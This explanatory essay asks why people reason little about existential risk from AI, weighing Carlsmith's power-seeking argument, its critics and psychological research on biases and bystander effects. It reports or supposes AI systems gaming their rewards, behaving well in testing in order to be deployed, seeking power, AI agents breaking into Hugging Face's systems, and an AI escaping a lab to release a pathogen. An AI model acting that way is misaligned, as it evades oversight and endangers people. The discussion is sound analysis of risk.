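# Barriers to reasoning about existential risk from AI, and rationality training as a remedy

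## The claim that people reason little about AI risk

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the risk that AI systems cause human extinction or a permanent, severe loss of humanity's control over its future. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about how large the risk is. In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles*, Anna Salamon (2020) reported that when people are introduced to questions about AI and the long-term future, even "a rather good scientist" often gets stuck on a stray intuition and thinks little further. Her example was a listener who decides that AIs would never cause such harm because they are our offspring, then changes the subject to lunch.

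Salamon co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Californian non-profit that teaches techniques for forming beliefs and making decisions. CFAR ran about 60 workshops, each four and a half days long, between 2012 and early 2020, and counts 1,317 workshop alumni. In *What's going on at CFAR?*, Salamon (2025) counts about 1,900 guests at all programmes of that length or longer. CFAR then hibernated for about five years, according to *CFAR update, and New CFAR workshops* (2025). It resumed the workshops in November 2025, and Davis_Kingsley and pregreene announced another for autumn 2026 in *Upcoming CFAR Workshop*. The remark about the scientist comes from Salamon's account of why the workshops exist. She wrote that CFAR built a way for people to practise thinking for themselves on questions where they would normally do whatever their neighbours do.

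Salamon's report is weak evidence because she does not say how many people she or her colleagues introduced to the subject, what they told them, or how many got further than the offspring remark. The one number in her essay, "small hundreds" of conversations over twelve years, refers to people who were already on their way to taking the risk seriously, so they cannot serve as the sample. She also had a stake in the question. She joined the field in 2008, when by her later estimate perhaps five full-time equivalents were working on the problem, and she recalls feeling isolated from almost everyone, since for them the risk "somehow couldn't register". Someone in that position is often brushed off and has reason to remember it, and she ran the training she was offering as the remedy. She may still be right, since teachers who have watched many beginners often know where beginners get stuck,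 but her claim is a hypothesis that needs testing.

### The argument in five steps

To judge whether somebody has reasoned about the risk, we need to know what there is to reason about. Carlsmith (2021) wrote one of the most careful statements of the case, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, while at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He asks whether six premises will all come true by 2070. His argument, slightly condensed, is as follows.

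1. People build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (scientific research, engineering, strategy, persuasion), and that make and carry out plans using a fairly accurate model of the world.
2. Some of these systems have aims other than those their designers intended. Making AI systems pursue what their designers intend is the problem of *AI alignment*.
3. Most aims give a capable agent reason to preserve itself and gain resources, whatever else it wants. This claim is called *instrumental convergence*.
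4. People do not notice the fault in time, or they notice and fail to correct it.
5. The systems kill humanity, or permanently take away its power over its own future.

Carlsmith makes each premise conditional on the ones before it, so the probabilities multiply. Someone who gave each of the five premises a 70 per cent chance, granting the earlier ones, would give the conclusion about a 17 per cent chance. Carlsmith's own estimate was about 5 per cent, which he called highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10 per cent. A person can also reject the conclusion by finding a single weak premise, and there are serious objections to every one.

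The philosopher David Thorstad collects objections to the argument in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), including doubt that systems powerful enough to disempower humanity will be technically feasible by 2070. To suggest that the human brain isn't an upper limit, Carlsmith notes that neurons fire at most some hundreds of times a second, while a modern computer's clock runs about ten million times faster. That comparison bears on what is eventually possible but not on when, so a doubter can accept it and still think 2070 is too early.

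The case that AI systems may develop unintended aims rests partly on small observed failures. One group wanted a system to stack a red toy brick on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red brick's bottom face, but the system flipped the red brick over instead. Another system, trained to open chests with keys, collected keys and ignored chests. Thorstad objects that these systems were very simple and that slight misalignment is harmless anyway. A machine that cared a little too much about people drinking green tea, for example, would count as misaligned. He also tested a thought experiment in which a machine told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours in order to run trials. When he proposed this plan to GPT-4o, which he called far from the best language model available, it refused on moral grounds. How much this shows depends on whether a system that understands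 what people want also shares those aims. Carlsmith expects a sufficiently sophisticated system to know which behaviour its testers are looking for, even if its objectives give it no other reason to behave that way. If so, a good answer in a chat is evidence that a system understands what people want, but only weak evidence that it shares their aims.

Thorstad gives most of his attention to instrumental convergence. In the standard formulation, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some intermediate goals would help an agent reach a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Thorstad objects that an agent will not necessarily pursue something just because it would be useful, since agents care about several things at once. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he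 could get away with it. The risk argument requires an even stronger claim, that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to formalise the claim that artificial agents would seek power by default. In one of their toy environments, an agent's first move takes it into a left-hand room, into a right-hand room, or into a state where it stays switched off for good. The rooms offer several possible futures and the off state offers one. If the rewards are shuffled among the states, at least as many shuffles favour entering a room as favour switching off, and in that sense most goals favour staying on. Thorstad replaces the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states (counting sheep, say) that the agent can enter but never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the same counting shows that most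 goals favour going there. Either designers therefore have an easy way to make a dangerous agent harmless, or a clever agent would see that the states in Dreamland are much alike and treat it like the off state, in which case counting states was never a good guide to what agents will do. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes that Thorstad and others have found a lack of support for the claim but have not shown it to be false. That seems right, and it leaves a central part of the argument uncertain.

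An obvious objection is that people will correct AI systems that go wrong, as they fix other things that break. Nobody wants a system that ignores instructions, and Carlsmith agrees that even reckless developers will not knowingly deploy an obviously useless one. He also concedes that drug companies compete hard to be first without a general collapse in drug safety, possibly because regulation, liability and the market prevent it. He worries about systems that are useful and pass their tests. He imagines chimpanzees engineered to be cleverer than people, who will design vaccines and win elections for their keepers in return for food and entertainment. They would take power if it got them more of either. Some people would use them despite knowing the danger, and people who refused would lose ground to those who used them. The objection is strong for faults that show up early, but much weaker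 for a system that behaves well in testing in order to be deployed and gain influence.

The last step is a large one. Carlsmith sets the threshold for "high-impact" power-seeking at a trillion dollars of damage. Damage on that scale would be terrible, but it would leave nearly everyone alive and governments in place. "Disempowerment" can also mean several things, and Thorstad points out that even if milder kinds occur, one can ask whether the most troubling kinds will.

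### Four things that "little reasoning" can mean

A person can think about AI risk without having come across Dreamland, but someone who has reasoned about the risk should be able to say roughly which step of the argument they reject, or why they accept every step. Someone who doesn't say this may be in any of four quite different conditions, each of which occurs both among people who accept the risk and among people who dismiss it.

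People may have formed no view on AI risk and, when asked unexpectedly whether AI could end humanity, make up an answer on the spot. If so, their answers would change when the question was repeated a month later or reworded, even if they had learned nothing in between. Some would also choose "don't know" if it were offered. Ticking "very concerned" takes no more thought than ticking "not at all", so an anxious answer can reflect as little thought as a calm one. Some people may even lack a worked-out view because they suspect that the danger is real. Many told Salamon that they chose not to think much about the subject in case it destabilised them.

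An *unexamined intuition* is a real opinion, often a steady one, that the person hasn't yet supported with reasons. The offspring remark is an example. One can detect such an intuition by asking for the reason and then changing the facts. Would the listener still feel safe if the system had learned nothing from human beings, or if people they distrust had built it? If their confidence stays the same whatever the details, it wasn't based on them. People who believe in the risk have intuitions like this too, and Salamon describes people finding in themselves an opaque feeling that AI is safe, or likely, or unlikely. A common one on the worried side is that cleverer beings will do to us what we have done to chimpanzees. Carlsmith, who is worried himself, calls that thought suggestive and far from airtight. Chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice,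 and they did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people can shape the machines they build. An intuition may also be the start of a decent argument. With some work, the offspring remark comes close to Thorstad's point that models trained on a large amount of human writing pick up a good deal of human moral understanding.

*Deference* means adopting the view of others instead of assessing the argument oneself. It is often sensible, and everybody does it for some of the steps, since few people can check how a language model works. An experimenter could identify it by varying the source and the argument separately. Someone who defers changes their view when they learn that experts disagree with them, but hardly changes it when a bad argument replaces a good one. People can defer in either direction, dismissing the risk because their professor does or fearing it because their friends do.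 Salamon says one trouble of new believers is the thought that they should defer to more or less anyone at a prominent AI-safety organisation about their own career. *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* (2016) explained CFAR's turn towards AI safety partly on the grounds that poor collective thinking hindered efforts to reduce the risk more than a shortage of people who verbally endorsed them. A commenter who agreed that AI safety was important feared that the change would put more pressure on people to accept the community's consensus and leave them less room to think it through. Nine years later Salamon wrote that some guests had come to the workshops expecting people who knew the answer to tell them what to do.

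The remaining possibility is that a brief remark expresses a considered view. Thorstad, asked in passing, might say only that he does not think AIs will want to take over, and a bystander could easily mistake this for the offspring remark. Carlsmith might say "a bit over ten per cent", which sounds like a guess. People can also have considered reasons for declining to engage. Some hold that long chains of argument about events decades away deserve very little weight, and a person who has thought that through may well look bored on hearing another. Only time and further questions can bring out a considered view. Someone who holds one can name the step they doubt, give the best case against their own position, and say what would change their mind. Fluency alone is a poorer sign, since people can find reasons for an opinion after they have formed it.

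People can rarely tell these conditions apart from a short conversation at a party or a conference. Salamon may have seen a good deal of unexamined intuition, but some of the people she met may have been deferring to others or may have held settled opinions they didn't feel like defending. She would also have been less likely to notice a lack of reasoning in listeners who agreed with her.

The first question is how often people who hear the argument fail to reason about it, and whether those who accept it reason any better than those who reject it. The second is whether training changes anything. Salamon reports that a fair number of people who started at CFAR's workshops went on to careers in AI alignment and gave the workshops part of the credit. Better reasoning could explain these career changes, but so could deference to the instructors. Testing the effect of training therefore requires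 comparing how trained and untrained people reason about the argument, whichever conclusion they reach.

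## Cognitive barriers proposed from studies of judgement

If people who hear about AI risk do often stop at a stray intuition, ordinary errors of judgement may partly explain why. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks* (2008) describes about ten errors documented by psychologists and suggests how each might distort people's view of a threat to the whole species. A decade later Andrew Critch, who also works on AI risk, drafted a shorter list for a report addressed to AI researchers. Many bias experiments had failed to replicate by then, so he included only effects he thought had held up. A prospective co-author feared that academic AI researchers would be too unfamiliar with cognitive science and asked him to remove the list from the report. Critch published it separately some years later.

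Critch considered a narrower group than Yudkowsky did, namely developers who have built a system that nobody could stop once it was running, and who judge its safety by feel. He expected them to overrate their control over it, to grow fond of it through daily contact, to stick with a failing design because of the work they had already put in, and to think that bad outcomes happen to other people. Reviewers have pooled 208 experiments on the effect of repeated contact and 53 on the illusion of control. Such effects could lead developers to trust their own product too much, but they don't obviously explain why a scientist with no product to defend would avoid discussing existential risk from AI.

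### Availability and scope neglect

People judge how likely something is partly by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the *availability heuristic*. Yudkowsky's main illustration is a 1962 study by Kates, who wrote that people on flood plains "appear to be very much prisoners of their experience". They did not worry about losses greater than those from floods they had recently lived through. Dams can make this worse because they stop small floods, so people take fewer precautions. The rare large flood then does so much damage that average yearly damage rises. Yudkowsky infers that people will tend to underestimate the risk of extinction, since humanity has never gone extinct.

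The evidence that availability affects judgements of risk is fairly good. In a 1978 study, people overestimated rare causes of death and thought homicide killed more people than diabetes. A follow-up found that such errors correlated closely with coverage in two newspapers (.85 and .89). The evidence for extending the argument from floods to extinction is weaker. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked ordinary people how likely extinction was within about a century. The median answer was 5 per cent among Americans and 15 per cent in a Chinese sample, compared with 6 per cent in an earlier survey of 80 specialists in extinction risk. The lay figures are uncertain, because answers to such questions depend on the wording, and in an earlier study only 3.1 per cent of participants expected extinction within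 100 years. Still, a public that could not imagine an unprecedented disaster should have given much lower numbers. Films may have supplied the missing examples, and Yudkowsky himself complains that journalists cite the *Terminator* films as if they were documentaries.

*Scope neglect* means valuing an outcome almost the same however many people or things it affects. In the best-known demonstration, Desvousges and colleagues asked three groups how large a tax increase they would accept to put nets over oil ponds in which migrating birds drown. The group that read about 2,000 birds offered $80 on average, the group that read about 20,000 offered $78, and the group that read about 200,000 offered $88. The usual explanation is that people picture one exhausted bird soaked in oil and pay according to how the picture makes them feel. However, stronger feelings do not always lead to larger donations.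 *Victim identifiability, number of victims, and unit asking in charitable giving* describes four studies in which identifying a victim produced the intended feelings but did not reliably raise donations.

The bird study has also had critics. Carson (1997), in *Contingent Valuation Surveys and Tests of Insensitivity to Scope*, listed over 30 studies in which separate groups offered significantly more money for more of something, including a reanalysis of another survey about birds in oil ponds. He blamed the contrary results on small samples, hurried telephone or shopping-mall interviews, and respondents' doubts that anyone would carry out the larger programme. When a survey described the goods properly, people paid attention to details. For example, respondents valued two successive rises in the level of California's Mono Lake but placed much less value on a third, which would have toppled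 many of the lake's famous mineral towers. Both sides had interests in the matter. Exxon sponsored research critical of these surveys, Desvousges testified for oil and chemical companies, and Carson was defending a method he used himself. Whitehead (2024) was still arguing with Desvousges and colleagues about it three decades later.

The two sides mostly test different claims. Carson tests whether people will pay more for a larger benefit, and they usually will, but his tests don't show how much more. Yudkowsky cites a survey on drinking water, by Carson and a colleague, in which a 600-fold increase in the risk of death raised the average payment about fourfold, from $3.78 to $15.23. So people do notice size when a survey makes it clear, but their payments grow far more slowly than the size does. Better presentation helps. In *Can Virtual Reality Enhance Scope Sensitivity?*, Chung (2025)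 found that a good video was as effective as virtual reality at making payments for Amazon rainforest depend on the amount protected. Critch included scope neglect in his list of effects that had replicated and apparently cited Carson's paper in support, although Carson argues that people are not generally insensitive to scope.

Scope neglect could explain why people care too little about extinction compared with smaller disasters, but not why someone thinks extinction by AI is unlikely.

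### Strange claims and beliefs held only in words

The *absurdity heuristic* means rejecting a claim because it sounds strange, without examining the grounds for it. It looks much like a justified low prior, which is a low probability given to a claim before seeing the specific evidence for it. Many people have predicted the end of the world and all have been wrong so far, so it is reasonable to start out doubting the next prediction. But someone with a justified low prior raises that probability when evidence supports the claim, while someone using the heuristic keeps rejecting it as before. Suppose a physicist gives a claim one chance in a thousand, then sees a result that is fifty times likelier if the claim is true than if it is false. Her odds should rise from 1:999 to 50:999, or roughly one chance in twenty. She can still disbelieve the claim, but it has become worth checking.

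Yudkowsky supports this point with an anecdote, though he cites experiments for others. When Leo Szilard proposed that a chain reaction could be used to build nuclear weapons, the physicist Enrico Fermi answered "Nuts!" and thought the possibility too remote to investigate. The story is weak evidence. Fermi built the first nuclear reactor within a few years, so he did change his mind in response to evidence. We also remember his remark because Szilard was right. Physicists have presumably been right to dismiss many other strange proposals, but people rarely retell those stories.

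People can also agree that a statement is true without expecting anything in particular to follow from it. Yudkowsky noticed that people who would be horrified to hear that their child had cancer will calmly discuss the extinction of humanity, even though it would include the child's death. He suggested that they associate the phrase "extinction of humanity" with myths and novels, and he called this an anecdotal observation.

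People may say that reducing extinction risk is a priority without treating it as one, and some of the survey answers that Coleman and colleagues collected fit this pattern. In one American sample of 185 people, 62.7 per cent agreed that reducing extinction risk should be society's very highest priority. When asked how likely extinction would have to be to deserve that place, 71.4 per cent named a figure above their own estimate of the risk. At least a third of the sample must therefore have given both answers, which contradict each other. In another sample, people ranked eight issues and placed extinction sixth, just behind law and order. People can agree with a survey statement without weighing it against other issues, as ranking requires them to do. Similarly, people who accept the argument about AI can repeat that it will probably kill everyone and still plan their lives as though it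 will not.

### Underestimating exponential growth

A quantity that doubles at regular intervals grows slowly at first and then very fast, but people who extend such a series by eye tend to draw something close to a straight line. Suppose, using invented numbers, that AI systems can now complete tasks that take a person 1 hour, and that this length doubles every 4 months. After two years, or six doublings, the length is 2<sup>6</sup> = 64 hours. A straight line through the first two points (1 hour now, 2 hours in 4 months) reaches only 7 hours, which is too low by a factor of about 9. After three years the line reaches 10 hours and the doubling series reaches 512, a difference of more than fiftyfold.

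Exponential growth bias has the most convincing experiments behind it of the five mechanisms. Psychologists have documented it since the 1970s, even among people with an advanced mathematical education, according to *Exponential Growth Bias of Infectious Diseases*. In March 2020, Lammers, Crusius and Gast (2020), in *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, asked Americans to guess the number of coronavirus cases on each of the previous five days. The average guesses formed nearly a straight line. They were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, and they understated the growth by 45.7 per cent. In another experiment, the researchers told participants the current number of cases and that it doubled every three days, then asked them to predict the total 15 days ahead. Half the participants worked up to the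 answer in three-day steps. Their final estimates were 173 per cent higher than those of participants who guessed the total directly, and they were more willing to support social distancing.

Knowing about the bias does not prevent it. In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, between 83 and 91 per cent of participants, depending on how the question described growth, expected other people to underestimate the number of cases. The participants then underestimated it themselves. They did better when the researchers stated growth as a doubling time instead of a daily percentage. Hutzler, Richlan and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, found that people made much more accurate estimates from charts with a logarithmic scale, on which each doubling takes up the same height. Researchers often report AI progress in these two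 ways, so people who read their reports are probably less prone to the error than people who judge progress from their memory of successive chatbots.

Nathan Meikle of the University of Kansas has studied exponential growth bias in judgements about AI. He found that the bias tends to make people underestimate AI capabilities, according to the university's article *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds*. People also rejected the unwelcome implications of rapid progress even when they had predicted the rate of growth themselves, a problem that correcting their arithmetic would not fix. Professional forecasts have erred in the same direction. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes contests in which forecasters underestimated progress on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and experts underestimated it by more. Assuming linear growth is only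 one possible reason for these errors, since a test score with a maximum of 100 per cent cannot keep doubling for long.

Using this bias to explain why people doubt AI risk assumes that AI progress is exponential and will remain so. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that AI may be another case of "humanity not understanding the exponential function", and extrapolates from a seven-month doubling time to systems roughly 5,000 times more capable than GPT-4 by 2030. The doubling time comes from METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, based on how long the tasks take humans. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-shaped curve to METR's data and concluded that growth had already passed its fastest point. METR has since measured a model at 16 hours or more,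 which is evidence against such an early slowdown, though METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable. Someone who accepts Ge and colleagues' conclusion would predict far less than 64 hours in the illustration above without making an arithmetic mistake.

### How people judge extinction

The experiments closest to the subject test how people judge human extinction from any cause. *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber, 2019) used a version of a comparison proposed by the philosopher Derek Parfit. Participants considered three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80 per cent of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. In every group tested, most people ranked the outcomes in that order, from best to worst. The difference between the first two outcomes is larger if the immediate deaths matter most, but the difference between the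 last two is larger if the loss of humanity's whole future matters most, which would make extinction uniquely bad.

Schubert and colleagues put the question to 1,251 people in Britain, 855 in the United States and 196 students at Oxford, and randomly assigned them different versions of it. They also asked 71 people who considered existential risk the most important cause to work on. The table shows what share of those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order found extinction uniquely bad.

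| Version of the question | British public | American public | Oxford students | People committed to reducing existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras die instead of people | 44% | 35% | – | – |
| People become sterile instead of dying | 47% | 29% | – | – |
| Prompt to consider long-term consequences | 50% | 39% | – | – |
| Survivors' descendants enjoy a very long and happy future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

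The researchers conclude that people concentrate on the victims and overlook the future unless reminded of it. The replication across countries is a strength, although the effect of sterility found in Britain was not statistically significant in the United States. People who did better on a test of resisting the first answer that comes to mind were somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad.

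However, the long-term prompt was more than a reminder, because it added the assumption that humanity could recover from losing 80 per cent of its members. The unprompted version left this open, and a person who thinks civilisation would never recover has good reason to find the death of 80 per cent nearly as bad as the death of everyone. Some participants may therefore have changed their answers because of this assumption. After the prompt, half of the British group and three-fifths of the American group still did not find extinction uniquely bad. They may care more about people who already exist, which is a respectable moral view, not an error of reasoning. The high figures among people committed to the cause are unsurprising, since people who find extinction uniquely bad are the most likely to join it.

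Coleman and colleagues also tried to change people's priorities. In one experiment, they asked 1,000 Americans how likely extinction would have to be to become society's highest priority. Half first answered the same question about a risk that would kill everyone in a city of one million. Considering the city first lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20 to 9.5 per cent. This is a small change by the standard of expected value, which is the probability of an outcome multiplied by its size. The world has about 8,000 times as many people as the city, so even someone who would put the city first only if its destruction were certain should accept a threshold for extinction of about 0.01 per cent. The lower threshold made no significant difference when participants later chose whether to prioritise extinction risk or healthcare, education, law and order, transport or homelessness.

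In a second experiment with 568 participants, some received 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value, with practice problems. Most learned the method, with 85.4 per cent solving at least two of the three problems, but their priorities and thresholds did not change. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction was 5 per cent, against 12 per cent in the untrained group, so the training lowered estimates that believers in the risk might have hoped it would raise. Perhaps participants could not apply the method to a new problem, or perhaps their priorities never rested on such calculations. In either case, scope neglect is a poor explanation of those priorities if they stay the same when people's sense of scale changes.

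### Telling a bias from a disagreement

Of these experiments, only Meikle's was specifically about AI. The others concerned floods, birds, a virus and extinction in general. Applying their results to AI risk assumes that people handle arguments about the aims of future machines the way they handle questions about these other subjects. That may be true, but these experiments can't establish it.

The same literature also describes errors that make people believe in AI risk too readily. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group of professional analysts for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group judged the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would then be broken off. The second group gave higher probabilities, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone.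 Carlsmith's case for the risk is also a chain of events, and a reader who follows it as a story may think the outcome more likely than the product of the steps' probabilities. Yudkowsky would answer that extinction can come about in many ways and that people underestimate the chance that at least one of several events will occur. For example, seven independent dangers of 10 per cent each give a 52 per cent chance that at least one occurs. Which error matters more depends on whether AI catastrophe requires one long chain of events or could happen by many short routes, and psychology can't settle that.

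Believing in the risk can also be rewarding. A programmer with a good salary and interesting work may still want to matter on the largest possible scale, and the idea that a few people could save the future from AI offers that chance. Experts on the risk can be overconfident too. Yudkowsky recalls once giving a 90 per cent chance that AI would be developed between 2005 and 2025, with the peak in 2018, and by 2008 he called this "complete gibberish". Feelings about a technology can also distort judgements of its risk in either direction. In experiments by Finucane and colleagues, people who learned that a technology had larger benefits came to think it less risky, although they had learned nothing about its risks. Someone who loves using AI may therefore underrate its dangers, and someone who resents AI companies may overrate them.

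With enough biases to choose from, one can explain any opinion. A critic can attribute a risk estimate of 0.1 per cent to a failure to imagine the unprecedented, a habit of extrapolating in straight lines, or reliance on whether other people seem worried, and an estimate of 50 per cent to watching too many films, falling for a vivid story, or wanting to be important. These explanations don't show which estimate is closer to the truth. Yudkowsky gave much the same warning at the end of his chapter, where he advised readers to refute an opponent's factual errors first and added that if there are none, the psychology hardly matters.

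A bias and a disagreement lead to different predictions, though. If someone's view of AI risk depends on a bias, it should change when an experimenter corrects the error without supplying new facts about AI. If it depends on a disagreement, it should not change, and the person should be able to name the claim they dispute. Lammers and colleagues came close to this design, since both groups in their prediction experiment had the same facts about the virus and differed only in how they did the calculation. Researchers could tell two groups that task length starts at 1 hour and doubles every 4 months, have one group work through two years of growth step by step, and then ask both how likely AI is to escape human control. If the group that worked through the steps gives higher probabilities, assuming linear growth was lowering the other group's estimates. Participants disagree about the facts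 if they reach 64 hours but expect the trend to flatten before then, or if they accept the 64 hours but doubt that capable machines would seek power.

People who already accept the risk could take a matching test. Half would estimate the probability of a detailed story in which an AI system copies itself out of a laboratory, earns money and releases a pathogen that kills everyone. The other half would estimate the probability that AI causes human extinction by any route. The story is one of those routes, so it can't be more probable. If the group that reads the story still gives the higher estimate, part of their belief comes from how vivid the story is.

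## Social and emotional barriers

Someone who would respond sensibly to a danger when alone may ignore it in a group because nobody else looks worried. In 1968, the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley tested this by letting smoke into a room while people filled in questionnaires.

### The smoke-filled room

In one experiment, smoke came into a room through a vent in the wall. Yudkowsky gives the results in his chapter on biases. Of the participants who sat alone, 75 per cent left the room to report the smoke. When three participants sat together, someone reported it in only 38 per cent of the groups. When a participant sat with two actors who ignored the smoke, only 10 per cent of participants reported it. Groups were also slower. According to a textbook from CNM, a college in New Mexico, 75 per cent of the lone participants had reported the smoke within four minutes, but only 12 per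 cent of the groups had.

In an experiment described in Weird Universe's *The Smoke-Filled Room*, actors glanced at smoke in the room, shrugged and went on writing. If anyone asked them about it, they said "I dunno". Nine of the ten participants stayed with the actors for the full six minutes. The experimenters, quoted in the article, reported that these nine coughed, rubbed their eyes and opened the window, but did not report the smoke.

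If each member of a group of three had been as likely to report the smoke as a person alone, someone would have reported it in about 98 per cent of the groups (1 − 0.25<sup>3</sup>). The actual figure was much lower, at 38 per cent, though that was three of only eight groups.

The participants may have been embarrassed to look worried, so each hid their unease and saw only calm faces. Psychologists call this *pluralistic ignorance*, in which many people privately hold a view and each wrongly thinks the others do not. Katja Grace (2021) of the research group AI Impacts points out that Latané and Darley leaned towards a different explanation, that people saw the others were relaxed and concluded that the smoke was harmless. Participants who stayed did tend to say that it probably wasn't smoke. The difference matters for AI because an embarrassed person still suspects a danger and may admit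 it in private, whereas someone who has taken other people's calm as evidence has no hidden worry to admit.

People in a group may also leave a problem to somebody else. In another experiment, a student appeared to have an epileptic seizure. A lone bystander helped 85 per cent of the time, but groups of five helped only 31 per cent. Someone who hears about AI risk may similarly assume that experts would already be dealing with it if it were real.

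Later research found that the presence of others matters less when the danger is obvious. *The Bystander-Effect* (Fischer, Krueger and colleagues, 2011) pooled studies going back to the 1960s and found that the presence of others made people less likely to help, but that the effect was weaker in dangerous emergencies. The British Psychological Society describes an earlier experiment by Fischer in which participants saw a man become violent towards a woman. When the man was small and skinny, 50 per cent of participants went to help if they were alone and 6 per cent if they were with others. When he was large and brutish, 44 per cent went to help if they were alone and 40 per cent if they were with others.

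In a study of video footage from three places, reported by the podcast Skeptoid, someone intervened in about 90 per cent of public conflicts, most often when many people were present. The presence of others may still discourage each individual from helping. If five bystanders each had only a 37 per cent chance of stepping in, and decided independently, at least one would do so 90 per cent of the time.

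AI risk is more like the smoke in Latané and Darley's experiment than the large violent man, because people who look at the same AI systems disagree about whether they are dangerous. The presence of other people should therefore have a strong effect on how someone responds to AI risk. But the participants had six minutes, while people have had years to argue about AI, so we can't infer from the experiment how much other people's calm affects them.

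### Waiting for an alarm

In a 2017 essay, Yudkowsky argued that no event would make it socially safe to worry about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, until AGI existed. He pointed out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke is, but people leave when it rings because everyone knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody looks foolish for going. He expected the signs of AGI to remain open to dispute, as smoke is. He also expected experts to keep saying that AGI was decades away, because they judge the distance by how hard their own work feels with present tools. In 1901, two years before the Wright brothers' first powered flight, Wilbur told Orville that it was fifty years off.

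Yudkowsky recalled a conference panel where most of the famous AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them gave tentative answers, one of which was unloading a dishwasher without breaking anything. He concluded that most confident predictions of when AGI will arrive, whether soon or far off, did not come from any model of progress. This account relies on his memory of a single panel, but the question is worth asking anyone with a firm opinion on the date.

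He also proposed a way to detect social fear in oneself. Suppose someone thinks AGI has an even chance of arriving within 20 years, but feels too uncertain to do anything about it. They can imagine that everyone else gives the same estimate and agrees that it calls for action. If acting then feels much easier, their hesitation came from fear of what other people might think, since the estimate has not changed.

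Grace accepts that fear of embarrassment makes people too slow to respond to risks, but doubts that alarms solve the problem. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, a fire alarm also rang, and the participant, who was surrounded by actors, still stayed in the room. When a Woolworths shop burned in 1979, ten people died in its restaurant. By some accounts they were unwilling to leave before finishing their meals or paying the bill, though Grace is unsure how well supported that explanation is. She thinks concern usually spreads without an alarm, as evidence builds up and a few people risk looking foolish by speaking early, which makes it less embarrassing for others to join them.

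Events in 2026 mostly fit Grace's account. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said he agreed. An ordinary person is unlikely to look foolish for sharing a worry that the heads of two leading AI companies express in public. There was still no agreement about what to do, and the same month the Associated Press ran the headline *Trump vows to never 'stifle' AI as leading executives urge caution*.

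Yudkowsky was therefore right that people would keep arguing after dramatic events, but worry became respectable without an alarm. A defender could reply that he allowed for this, since he thought talk of AGI within 10 or 15 years might become acceptable shortly before AGI arrived. That makes his prediction hard to test. *AI fire alarm scenarios* sets a more definite standard, by which an alarm is roughly anything that makes 90 per cent of AI researchers sound more worried than Brian Christian, who wrote a book on AI alignment. Statements by company heads do not meet this standard.

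### Doing what the neighbours do

People may also hold back because they feel they have no right to an opinion. Salamon observed that people have beliefs even on subjects where they lack expertise or credentials. An accountant who hears the argument about AI may have a fairly definite expectation of what will happen, but say that the question is for experts and then act as her friends do. According to Salamon, this habit can stop people from thinking about the subject at all.

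Copying others can mislead a group even if nobody is embarrassed and everyone reasons perfectly. Economists call this an *information cascade*. Suppose that AI is initially equally likely to be safe or dangerous. Each person investigates privately and gets a signal, "safe" or "danger", that is right two times in three, and then they announce their verdicts one after another. Anyone whose evidence is evenly balanced goes by their own signal.

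A "safe" signal is twice as likely if AI is safe (2/3) as if it is dangerous (1/3), so it doubles the odds that AI is safe, while a "danger" signal halves them. The table shows four people who speak in order.

| Person | Private signal | Odds of safe to dangerous before own signal | Odds after own signal | Announces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | Safe | 1:1 | 2:1 | "Safe" |
| Ben | Safe | 2:1 | 4:1 | "Safe" |
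| Carla | Danger | 4:1 | 2:1 | "Safe" |
| Dev | Danger | 4:1 | 2:1 | "Safe" |

Carla can work out that Ana and Ben both received "safe" signals, because each would have announced "danger" otherwise. Her own "danger" signal halves the odds of "safe" from 4:1 to 2:1, which is still a probability of 2/3, so she announces "safe". She would have announced "safe" whatever her signal was, so Dev learns nothing from her announcement. He and everyone after him therefore start from 4:1, as she did.

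After ten people have spoken, all ten have said "safe", but their verdicts contain the evidence of only two signals. That evidence puts the odds on "safe" at 4 to 1, a probability of 80 per cent. An observer who mistook the verdicts for ten independent findings would put the odds at 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024 to 1. If all eight people after Ben had received "danger" signals, the ten signals together would favour danger by 64 to 1, and the group would still have said "safe" unanimously.

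If AI is dangerous, such a group will still settle on "safe" one time in five. Two signals in a pair are both wrong with probability 1/9 and both right with probability 4/9. Otherwise they cancel out and the process starts again.

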